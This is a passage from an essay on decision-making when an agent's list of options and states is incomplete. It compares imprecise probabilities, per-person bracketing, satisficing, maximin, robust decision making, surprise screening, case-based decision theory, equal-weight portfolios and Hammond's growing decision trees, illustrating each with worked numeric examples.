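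The example shows that imprecise probabilities can rank some options, but it helps a donor less, because she needs to know which mixture of real charities beats the one she is considering. DiGiovanni could also object that the example doesn't meet the empirical premise, since it stipulates exactly what each option can achieve.

### Degrees of preference

Vinding objects that, under maximality, a negligible fact can sharply change the verdict. Suppose an action might prevent a group of beings from being tortured for life, but on the worst reasonable estimate it adds a nanosecond of torture. Maximality makes this action incomparable with doing nothing, despite the overwhelming case for acting. If the agent then finds a trace of evidence that rules out the extra nanosecond, the action becomes strictly better than doing nothing.

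Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. If an action's value compared with doing nothing ranges from a negative number, L, to a positive one, U, one possible measure is

D = (L + U) / (U − L)

D is close to 1 when almost all of the range is positive and close to −1 when almost all of it is negative. If the donor's option B is to do nothing, A's range is −6.4 to 13.6 and D is 7.2/20, or 0.36. Narrowing d to between −40 and 40 raises D to 0.9, and narrowing it further to between −36 and 36 raises D to 1. The case for A therefore weakens gradually as the unlisted effects become harder to estimate.

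But the measure depends on the two ends of the range, the numbers the donor has least reason to trust. If she thinks d could be anything from −140 to 60, A's overall lead runs from −10.4 to 9.6 and D falls to −0.04, which slightly favours B. Similarly, Clifton's main worry is that the limits of the range are too vague to support even a verdict of degree. Vinding accepts that D can be vague, but expects far fewer unclear cases than under maximality.

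Comparing two actions that both have uncertain values causes another problem. Vinding's more general measure compares the midpoints of their ranges, and Clifton points out that consequences which are the same for both actions can then reverse the ranking. Vinding gives an example with four probability functions:

| | Expected value under each function | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
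| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The background adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options, so the difference between them stays the same under every function. Yet adding it changes the higher-ranked option from A to B. Vinding suggests this may be acceptable when we compare expectations about total outcomes. But it is hard to see why a donor's choice of charity should depend on events in a distant galaxy that neither charity can affect. Using the midpoint of the *differences* avoids the reversal, but Clifton notes that this version can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

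### Asking each person first

A donor might set aside the effects she is clueless about and decide on the rest. This is called *bracketing*, and DiGiovanni worries that the donor can choose what to set aside. She could keep the lives that a malaria charity saves and ignore its long-term effects, or keep one long-term risk and ignore everything else.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) proposes dividing the effects by person. For each person, the agent considers everything that might happen to them, in the near or distant future, and asks whether one option is better for them under every reasonable probability. The agent then sets aside the people for whom the answer is unclear and adds up the gains and losses of the others.

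The essay defends this method in a case that led Clifton, DiGiovanni and two colleagues to reject it in an earlier paper. The case involves three people and an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
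| B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A is certainly better for Person 1. It is better for Person 2 only if the event's probability is above 2/3, and for Person 3 only if it is below 1/3. The agent therefore sets Persons 2 and 3 aside and chooses A, even though B is certain to produce 9 more units of welfare in total. In the "top-down" method preferred in the earlier paper, the agent looks for the largest groups whose combined welfare she can compare. Here she can compare the total for all three people, so she chooses B.

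Impartial Partially argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Person 1 has a complaint against B, while neither of the others has a definite complaint against A. On this view, adding up everyone's welfare first hides Person 1's complaint, which is the only clear reason in the case.

Mogensen objects that we can describe the people differently. Suppose we call whoever would get 20 under B "Twiggy". A is certain to leave Twiggy with 0, so Twiggy has a definite complaint against A, much stronger than Person 1's complaint against B. This resembles Mahtani's point that what we believe about someone can depend on how we pick them out. The method avoids dividing effects arbitrarily, but anyone using it needs a reason to prefer the names "Person 2" and "Person 3" to "Twiggy".

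The method may also fail to help in real decisions. Many future people will exist only if the donor chooses A, and many others only if she chooses B. If their welfare counts, she may have large numbers of people on both sides and no way to add up their welfare. Impartial Partially replies that an unclear total is sometimes the correct answer, for example when A saves one person from malaria but might bring another into a life of terrible suffering. That reply is consistent, but it means the method isn't guaranteed to end cluelessness about the long term.

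### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West 2026) treats many missing considerations as conclusions that the agent could have drawn from facts she already knew. The conservationist may have known that moths eat plants and that Australia has native plants, but not connected the two facts. An agent with unlimited time to think would have no gaps of this kind.

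Suppose an agent's current estimate of A's lead over B is v, and she expects to revise it as she thinks further. If she can't predict the direction of the revisions, and R is the expected square of their total size, then the probability that unlimited reflection would reverse her ranking is at most

1 / [1 + v²/R]

If the lead is 3.6 and the typical total revision is 1.2, v²/R is 9, so the probability of a reversal is at most 10 per cent. If the typical revision is 7.2, the limit is 80 per cent, which is too high to be very reassuring. The agent can keep thinking until the limit is low enough for her.

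West proposes estimating R from how much the agent's estimate has moved so far. Chess programs do something similar. Stockfish, the leading program, searches longer when its preferred move keeps changing and stops sooner when the move stays the same. An agent can likewise use the history of reversals that makes DiGiovanni pessimistic to decide when to stop deliberating.

The estimate works best if people tend to think of the most important considerations first. West defends this as a claim about what seems important given the agent's own view of the world, and that view may be wrong. If a consideration that looked trivial turns out to be decisive, a long period of stability will have misled her. A reader also pointed out that chess programs rely on methods tested on huge numbers of games, whereas nobody has similarly tested a method for predicting the far future.

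Some gaps come from missing facts rather than unfinished thinking. The builders of Iceland's first hydropower plant couldn't have learned by reflection alone how much burning coal would warm the planet. West leaves such ignorance to ordinary Bayesian methods, and concedes that the most convincing historical reversals came from new facts. The formula also needs a single value for v and for R. DiGiovanni can accept the mathematics and still say that the agent has only a wide range for each, so the limit on reversals would also be a wide range.

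### What the argument requires

DiGiovanni posted a clarification on 1 September, according to the EA Forum's list of entries, in response to misunderstandings in the essays. One misunderstanding was that an agent must *know* what her idealised self would conclude. The agent only needs to expect A to be better, and this can be a rough judgement. If she has exactly as much reason to think that the idealised value is x as that it is −x, for every x, she should expect it to be 0.

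Several essays had pointed to good reasons for particular donations, such as the lives they save. DiGiovanni doesn't deny that these are reasons, but claims that the reasons on the other side are also weighty and that the balance is unclear. A critic therefore has to show that the reasons for the donation outweigh those against it.

DiGiovanni also clarifies that the argument relies on evidence that the unlisted effects are large and that the listed possibilities are too coarse to value, not on the mere possibility of unlisted reasons. If that possibility were enough to defeat a choice, no one could justify choosing a painkiller. Because of that coarseness, ignoring everything off the list would not make the options comparable. In the AI control example, the values varied even though the table covered every future.

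DiGiovanni says that everyday choices and choices about the impartial good differ in degree. This makes the argument harder to dismiss as general scepticism, but it also means the three premises can't settle any particular comparison by themselves. The donor still has to ask whether an effect as bad as −36 is reasonable for these two charities. If she thinks her evidence rules it out, she can accept the first two premises and still prefer A.

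## Decision rules that rely less on a complete list

An agent who can't justify any number for what she has left out may prefer a rule that doesn't require one. Several rules work without some part of the decision table, whether that is the full set of options, the probabilities, or even the states.

### Good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited time set an *aspiration level*, a standard for what is good enough, and take the first option they find that reaches it rather than looking for the best one. He called this *satisficing*. If the conservationist would be happy with anything worth at least 4, she can stop when she comes to the targeted chemical, which is worth 5, without listing all her options.

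Satisficing reduces the number of options she has to evaluate, but she still needs the states to evaluate each one. If she happens to look at the moth first, she values it at 5.2 using her two-column table, so she releases it.

She also needs a way to set the aspiration level. Suppose the options she could find have values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and finding and examining each one reduces her total value by 0.2. If her best option so far is worth t, the next has a (10 − t)/10 chance of beating it, by (10 − t)/2 on average, so the average gain from another look is (10 − t)²/20. At t = 8 this gain equals the 0.2 she loses by looking, so she should take the first option worth 8 or more. If each look reduced her total by 0.8, she should settle for 6. Satisficing at the level set this way maximises expected value, but to calculate that level she has to describe the options she hasn't found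 yet.

Hammond (2026) argues in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* that satisficing makes more sense as a way to choose how detailed a model to build than as a way to choose an option. Once the agent has a good enough model, she should pick the best option in it.

She also has to decide how long to spend on the model. Grant and Quiggin (2014), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, think the idea of finding the ideal amount of deliberation is self-contradictory for two reasons. Choosing how long to deliberate is also a decision, so she would first have to decide how long to deliberate about that, and so on without end. And to judge whether further possibilities are worth considering, she has to estimate what considering them would yield, which requires considering them.

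The second problem seems less serious to me than the first. West's method from the last section is based on how much her estimate has moved so far, so it doesn't require her to know what she will think of next. Any fixed habit, such as sleeping on every decision she can't undo, will end the regress, though she can't prove that one night was the right length of time.

### Preparing for the worst

Two older rules use states and outcomes but no probabilities. *Maximin* picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The other rule uses regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best option in a given state. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

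The table adds two columns to the conservationist's original two. In one, the cactus would overrun the farms unless the moth ate it. The other covers the familiar case of the native plants.

| | Eats cactus, farms safe anyway | Eats neither | Eats cactus, saving the farms | Eats native plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | 10 | −2 | 10 | −60 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

What each rule recommends depends on how many of the columns she has thought of:

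| Columns listed | Worst outcome: moth, status quo | Maximin | Largest regret: moth, status quo | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | −2, 0 | Status quo | 2, 10 | Moth |
| First three | −2, −5 | Moth | 2, 15 | Moth |
| All four | −60, −5 | Status quo | 60, 15 | Status quo |

Each new column reverses maximin's choice, and the last one also reverses minimax regret's. Expected utility gives an unlikely state little weight, but under maximin and minimax regret, possible damage to the native plants would determine the choice even if its probability were one in a million. Adding a catch-all column doesn't help either, because anyone applying these two rules would have to know the worst outcome it could contain.

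Maximin has the advantage that splitting a state into duplicates never changes an option's worst outcome, so it avoids the trouble that the principle of indifference had with the coloured balls. But it ignores everything except the worst outcome. If the conservationist adds a column in which an asteroid destroys the whole district whatever she does, all her options have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, she should ignore that column.

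Minimax regret ignores the asteroid, since no option would have done better, but it is sensitive to missing options. In the first two columns, it recommends the moth. Suppose the conservationist then thinks of a beetle worth −50 in the first state and 20 in the second. The largest regrets become 22 for the moth, 20 for the status quo and 60 for the beetle, so the rule now ranks the status quo above the moth, even though it rejects the beetle.

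*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* defends caution of this kind in a case where any probabilities would be arbitrary. A public health official has to decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns, knowing that it will prevent some deaths and cause others, but not how many. The official could fall back on a default, as doctors do with common practice, or compare worst cases. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler accept that neither is perfectly rational, because defaults favour the status quo and maximin violates the sure-thing principle. But they think inventing a probability and acting as if it were known is no better. That may be right for the official, who knows what could happen and lacks only the odds, but the conservationist didn't know what could happen.

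The same goes for rules that replace a single probability with a range, like the imprecise expected values of the last section. Svetlova and van Elst (2014) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* that most such rules still assume that the list of states is exhaustive. With her original two columns, the conservationist could set the probability that the moth eats the cactus at anything from 0.4 to 0.8. Releasing the moth would then be worth between 2.8 and 7.6, so it would be the better option even at the lowest probability.

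### Acceptable under many models

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for long-term policy. Analysts use it to find options that do acceptably under a wide range of assumptions. They run a proposed plan through many computer models, look for the conditions under which it fails, and use those failures to improve it.

A small version for the moth might have 20 models, combining five probabilities that it will eat native plants (0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2) with four values for the damage (−20, −40, −60 and −80). If the moth leaves native plants alone, releasing it is worth 5.2 on average, as before. Releasing it does at least as well as the status quo in 12 of the 20 models. The chemical's expected utility is never below 1 if its chance of working is between 30 and 90 per cent, so it is the more robust choice.

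By searching for failures, the conservationist also learns what she needs to find out. The moth does worse than the status quo if the probability of damage multiplied by its size exceeds about 4 or 5. She may not know either number, but an entomologist could tell her whether the product is likely to be near 1 or near 20.

The count of models is less trustworthy. If she had stopped at a probability of 0.1, the moth would have passed in 10 of 12 models instead of 12 of 20. Giving each model equal weight brings back the principle of indifference, so the result depends on how someone drew up the list. Running more models doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing. The chemical doesn't leak into a river in any of these models, so it would still look safe after a thousand more of the same design.

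A good analyst will ask how a plan could fail in ways the models don't include. This is probably the most useful part of the exercise, but it depends on who takes part.

### Screening out surprises

Grant and Quiggin have the agent deal with surprises before she maximises. She sorts her options into three groups:

1. Options that might lead to a bad outcome she can't foresee go to the bottom.
2. Options with no unforeseen outcomes go in the middle.
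3. Options that might lead to an unforeseen good outcome, but not a bad one, go to the top.

Within each group, the agent replaces any unforeseen outcome with the worst or best outcome she knows of and compares the options in the usual way. If none of the options can surprise her, she maximises expected utility. She never needs to assign a probability to a surprise, and the model allows that probability to be anything from 0 to 1. Grant and Quiggin prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks her options in this way.

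They use the model to interpret the *precautionary principle*. A well-known version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, holds that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the principle forbid every policy, including precaution, since every policy risks some harm. Weak versions often amount to little more than the claim that waiting for information can be worthwhile, which an ordinary maximiser already accepts.

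Under Grant and Quiggin's strong version, the agent should choose a surprise-free option if there is one. Their weak version excludes only options whose surprises could be worse than anything she can foresee. Both versions allow ordinary gambles with known outcomes, so they don't forbid everything. Grant and Quiggin apply both only where surprises are mostly bad, as with poorly understood environmental risks. In scientific research, where people hope for surprises, the presumption favours options that could bring them.

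Under either version, the conservationist can reject the moth without knowing that it might eat native plants, let alone how likely that is. She only has to recognise that releasing a foreign animal could go wrong in ways she can't foresee and that paying people to dig up cactus probably can't. Of these rules, this one requires the information she was most likely to have.

This screening is crude, though. In the model, if she doesn't entirely dismiss the chance that an option has an unforeseen bad outcome, that option ranks below a certainty of the worst outcome she knows. Taken literally, this means she should accept a sure loss of 60 to avoid a tiny risk of something unforeseen. If all her options might surprise her, they all go into the bottom group and the screening can't rank them. This is probably true of most big decisions, including hers, since a spreading cactus could have unforeseen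 effects too.

The sorting also depends on how she describes the options. Releasing the same moth could be described as "release a foreign insect", which sounds prone to surprises, or as "release an insect that starved on every other plant we offered it", which sounds much less so.

### Deciding by precedent

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, go further and drop the states altogether. The agent remembers past cases, each made up of a problem, what someone did about it and how it turned out. She scores an option by adding up its past results, each multiplied by how similar that case is to her present problem:

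U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r)

Here p is her present problem, q is a past problem in which someone chose a, r is the result, and s measures the similarity between the two problems. In *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, Gilboa and Schmeidler recommend the approach for situations in which states and probabilities are neither given nor easy to construct.

Suppose the conservationist knows of three earlier releases of foreign animals, all invented here.

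| Earlier release | Similarity | Result | Similarity × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insect against another cactus | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| A toad against beetles | 0.5 | −60 | −30 |
| A beetle against a weed | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **−19** |

The status quo has always given neutral results, so it scores 0, and she keeps the moth in its cage. She can decide this without imagining moths eating native plants, because she only has to know that the toad caused some kind of disaster.

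This rule still maximises a single quantity, with similarities in place of probabilities and remembered results in place of possible ones. The similarities needn't add up to 1, and they are just as open to dispute. If she describes her problem as "releasing an insect that eats only one kind of plant", the toad may seem much less relevant. With a similarity of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the toad contributes −6, and releasing the moth scores 5. The decision changes once the toad's similarity falls below about 0.18.

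The theory also has trouble with options that nobody has tried. In the original version they score 0, so a house in a neighbourhood the buyer knows well would score the same as a house in a strange town. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) therefore lets the agent compare pairs of problems and acts. Driving on the left in New York, for example, is similar to driving on the right in London. The paper shows how to derive the similarities from an agent's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. The main axiom is that if two different sets of past results each favour the same option over another, the combined results must favour it too. Gilboa and Schmeidler find this sensible in some cases but don't claim that rationality always requires it.

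Adding the same number to every utility never changes which option has the highest expected utility, but it can change a case-based choice because zero acts as an aspiration level. Suppose things get so bad that the conservationist regards a result of −12 as neutral, while nothing about the moth changes. The three results then count as 22, −48 and 22, and releasing the moth scores 17.6 − 24 + 6.6 = 0.2, which is slightly better than any untried option.

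An agent like this may also satisfice without meaning to. Once an option has a positive score, she will keep choosing it over untried ones that might be far better, and *Case-Based Optimization* notes that she may never maximise her utility even if she faces the same problem repeatedly. Gilboa and Schmeidler have shown that she will eventually find the best option in a repeated problem if her aspiration level adjusts in the right way. This result is of little help to the conservationist, because she won't face the decision to release the moth many times.

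Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020), in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, combined the two approaches in a model where the agent gives weight to both general theories and similar cases. This seems closer to how a sensible ecologist would think about the moth.

### Equal shares and optimised portfolios

Whether simple rules ever do better than maximising is partly a question of fact. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, contrast a manufacturer who wants to use as little tin as possible in a soup can with one designing a flight control system. The soup can maker can prove that a design is the best possible, but the flight control designer works in something like Binmore's large world, where looking for a provably best answer can do more harm than good.

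The best-known test comes from investing. In about the fourth century, Rabbi Issac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. Investors who follow modern portfolio theory, which Harry Markowitz founded in 1952, instead calculate the best division from each asset's average return, how much that return varies and how the assets move together. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 such models with the rule of putting an equal share into every asset.

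The study used seven sets of monthly returns, including American industries, international share indexes and groups of shares sorted by company size. It estimated each model's inputs from past returns and tested the model on later ones. No model was consistently better than dividing the money equally among the assets on any of three measures: the Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation), the risk-free return an investor would find equally attractive, and the amount of trading required.

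*1/N* (2006), an earlier draft, gives an example with two assets. Both have an average return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, and they move almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half and half. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent instead, the portfolio calculated as optimal puts 635 per cent of her money into the first asset and *minus* 535 per cent into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it. This is the optimizer's curse again, and here a tiny error also leads to an enormous bet.

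With enough data, the errors would shrink. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic Markowitz model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replied that the problem was the inputs. Expected returns estimated from short, recent samples are often implausible. The paper found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares when the estimates came from longer samples.

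Later evidence supports both sides to some extent. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the data sets with returns up to 2023. Using ten years of past data at a time, the optimising strategies had a significantly better Sharpe ratio than equal shares in 19 cases, up from 5 in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti attribute this to more volatile markets. When they let the strategies use all the data available at each point, the number of wins rose again, but no strategy won throughout. The Sharpe ratios of the basic Markowitz model show how uneven the results were:

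| Data | Equal shares | Markowitz, last ten years | Markowitz, all past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industries | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| S&P sectors | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| International indexes | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Of the Markowitz results here, only the 0.39 is a statistically reliable improvement over equal shares. The difficulty for an investor is choosing the right method without knowing in advance which row applies to her.

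This is good evidence against optimising with poor estimates. It is weaker evidence about incomplete descriptions, because these investors knew all their options and lacked only reliable numbers for them. Equal division also depends on the list at least as much as expected utility does. Someone who lists "shares" and "bonds" puts half her money into shares, but she puts in two thirds if she lists "American shares", "foreign shares" and "bonds". DeMiguel and colleagues offer the rule as a standard that anything more complicated ought to beat, not as a recommendation to investors.

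### Trees that grow

Hammond keeps maximisation but drops the assumption that anyone could write down the full list. The agent works with a *decision tree*, which sets out what she can choose now, what might happen next, what she could choose then, and so on. Because she can't follow every branch to its end, she cuts the tree short. The tree may also become "enlivened", which means that it grows new branches she couldn't have included beforehand.

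Hammond's main example is Odysseus, who has to sail past the Sirens on his way home. The sorceress Circe enlivens his decision tree three times. The values in the example are invented.

| What the tree includes | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sail near the Sirens' island, or take a detour | Sail near and get home early | 10 |
| The Sirens' singing, which nobody has resisted | Take the detour | 6 |
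| Wax for everyone's ears | Sail near, with wax | 10 |
| A rope to tie Odysseus to the mast | Sail near, with wax for the crew and the rope for Odysseus, who hears the song | 12 |

Earlier sailors chose the best plan in the first tree and died on the island. Circe saves Odysseus by making him aware of new possibilities.

The procedure that Hammond recommends has three steps, which the agent repeats after every decision:

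1. Discard the branches that her last choice, and what has happened since, have ruled out.
2. Enrich what is left with anything she now knows or has time to consider.
3. Maximise expected utility in the new tree, and act.

Wherever she has cut off a branch, she writes down a *subjective evaluation*, her estimate of what the missing part would be worth if she could analyse it fully. Chess programs do the same when they score a position they can't play out to the end. Unlike Karni and Vierø, who add "none of the above" to a fixed framework, Hammond doesn't assume that some larger list already has a place for every future discovery.

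The second step is easy to neglect. In a 2006 game against the program Deep Fritz, the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move that thousands of weaker players would have seen. He had planned his losing move since move 29 and rechecked his calculations many times before playing it on move 34. Hammond thinks Kramnik kept recalculating from an old picture of the game without updating it.

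The estimates at the cut branches can be quite good when the agent keeps her options open. Someone deciding how much to save can't list the products people will invent in the next 20 years, but she can form a reasonable view of how useful money will be to her then. Without Circe's advice, Odysseus is in a worse position. If he values the unexplored waters near the island at 5, he takes the detour. If he values them at 8, he sails to his death, so planning to revise the tree after each decision doesn't help him.

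### What would justify the choice of rule

A maximiser can adopt any of these rules as a procedure, just as she could adopt a quantilizer, while keeping expected utility as her criterion. If equal shares beat an optimised portfolio on average, she will choose equal shares.

To make that choice she needs a description of her procedures and how well they do. One approach is to ask when it is safe to maximise within a small world. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give two conditions that are enough. The first is that total utility splits into a part that depends only on what she has listed, L, and a part that depends only on what she hasn't, M:

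total utility = L + M + k · L · M

where k is a constant that never makes an improvement in either part count against her. The second is that the listed and unlisted events are probabilistically independent. If k is 0, the first condition is enough by itself. When the conditions hold, the best choice in the small world is also part of the best plan in the large one.

The conservationist's table met the conditions for her own health, which the moth didn't affect. It failed them for native plants, because the damage depended on both an option she had listed and a state she hadn't. She can't check the conditions for a state she has never thought of, but she can ask whether her options differ in how far their effects might spread. She ought to be wary of an option that involves a breeding population of moths, because its effects might spread far.

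She could also compare the procedures by their results. Suppose that choosing from her own tables gains her 3 on average when they leave out nothing important, and loses her 40 when they do. A rule of never releasing foreign animals always gives her 0. Maximising from her tables is then the better procedure if fewer than 3 in 43 of them (about 7 per cent) leave out something important. Estimating that share is much easier than working out what is missing, and someone who has made hundreds of similar decisions may be able to do it. The conservationist has only three earlier releases to go on, so she would be guessing whether the figure is 2 per cent or 20.
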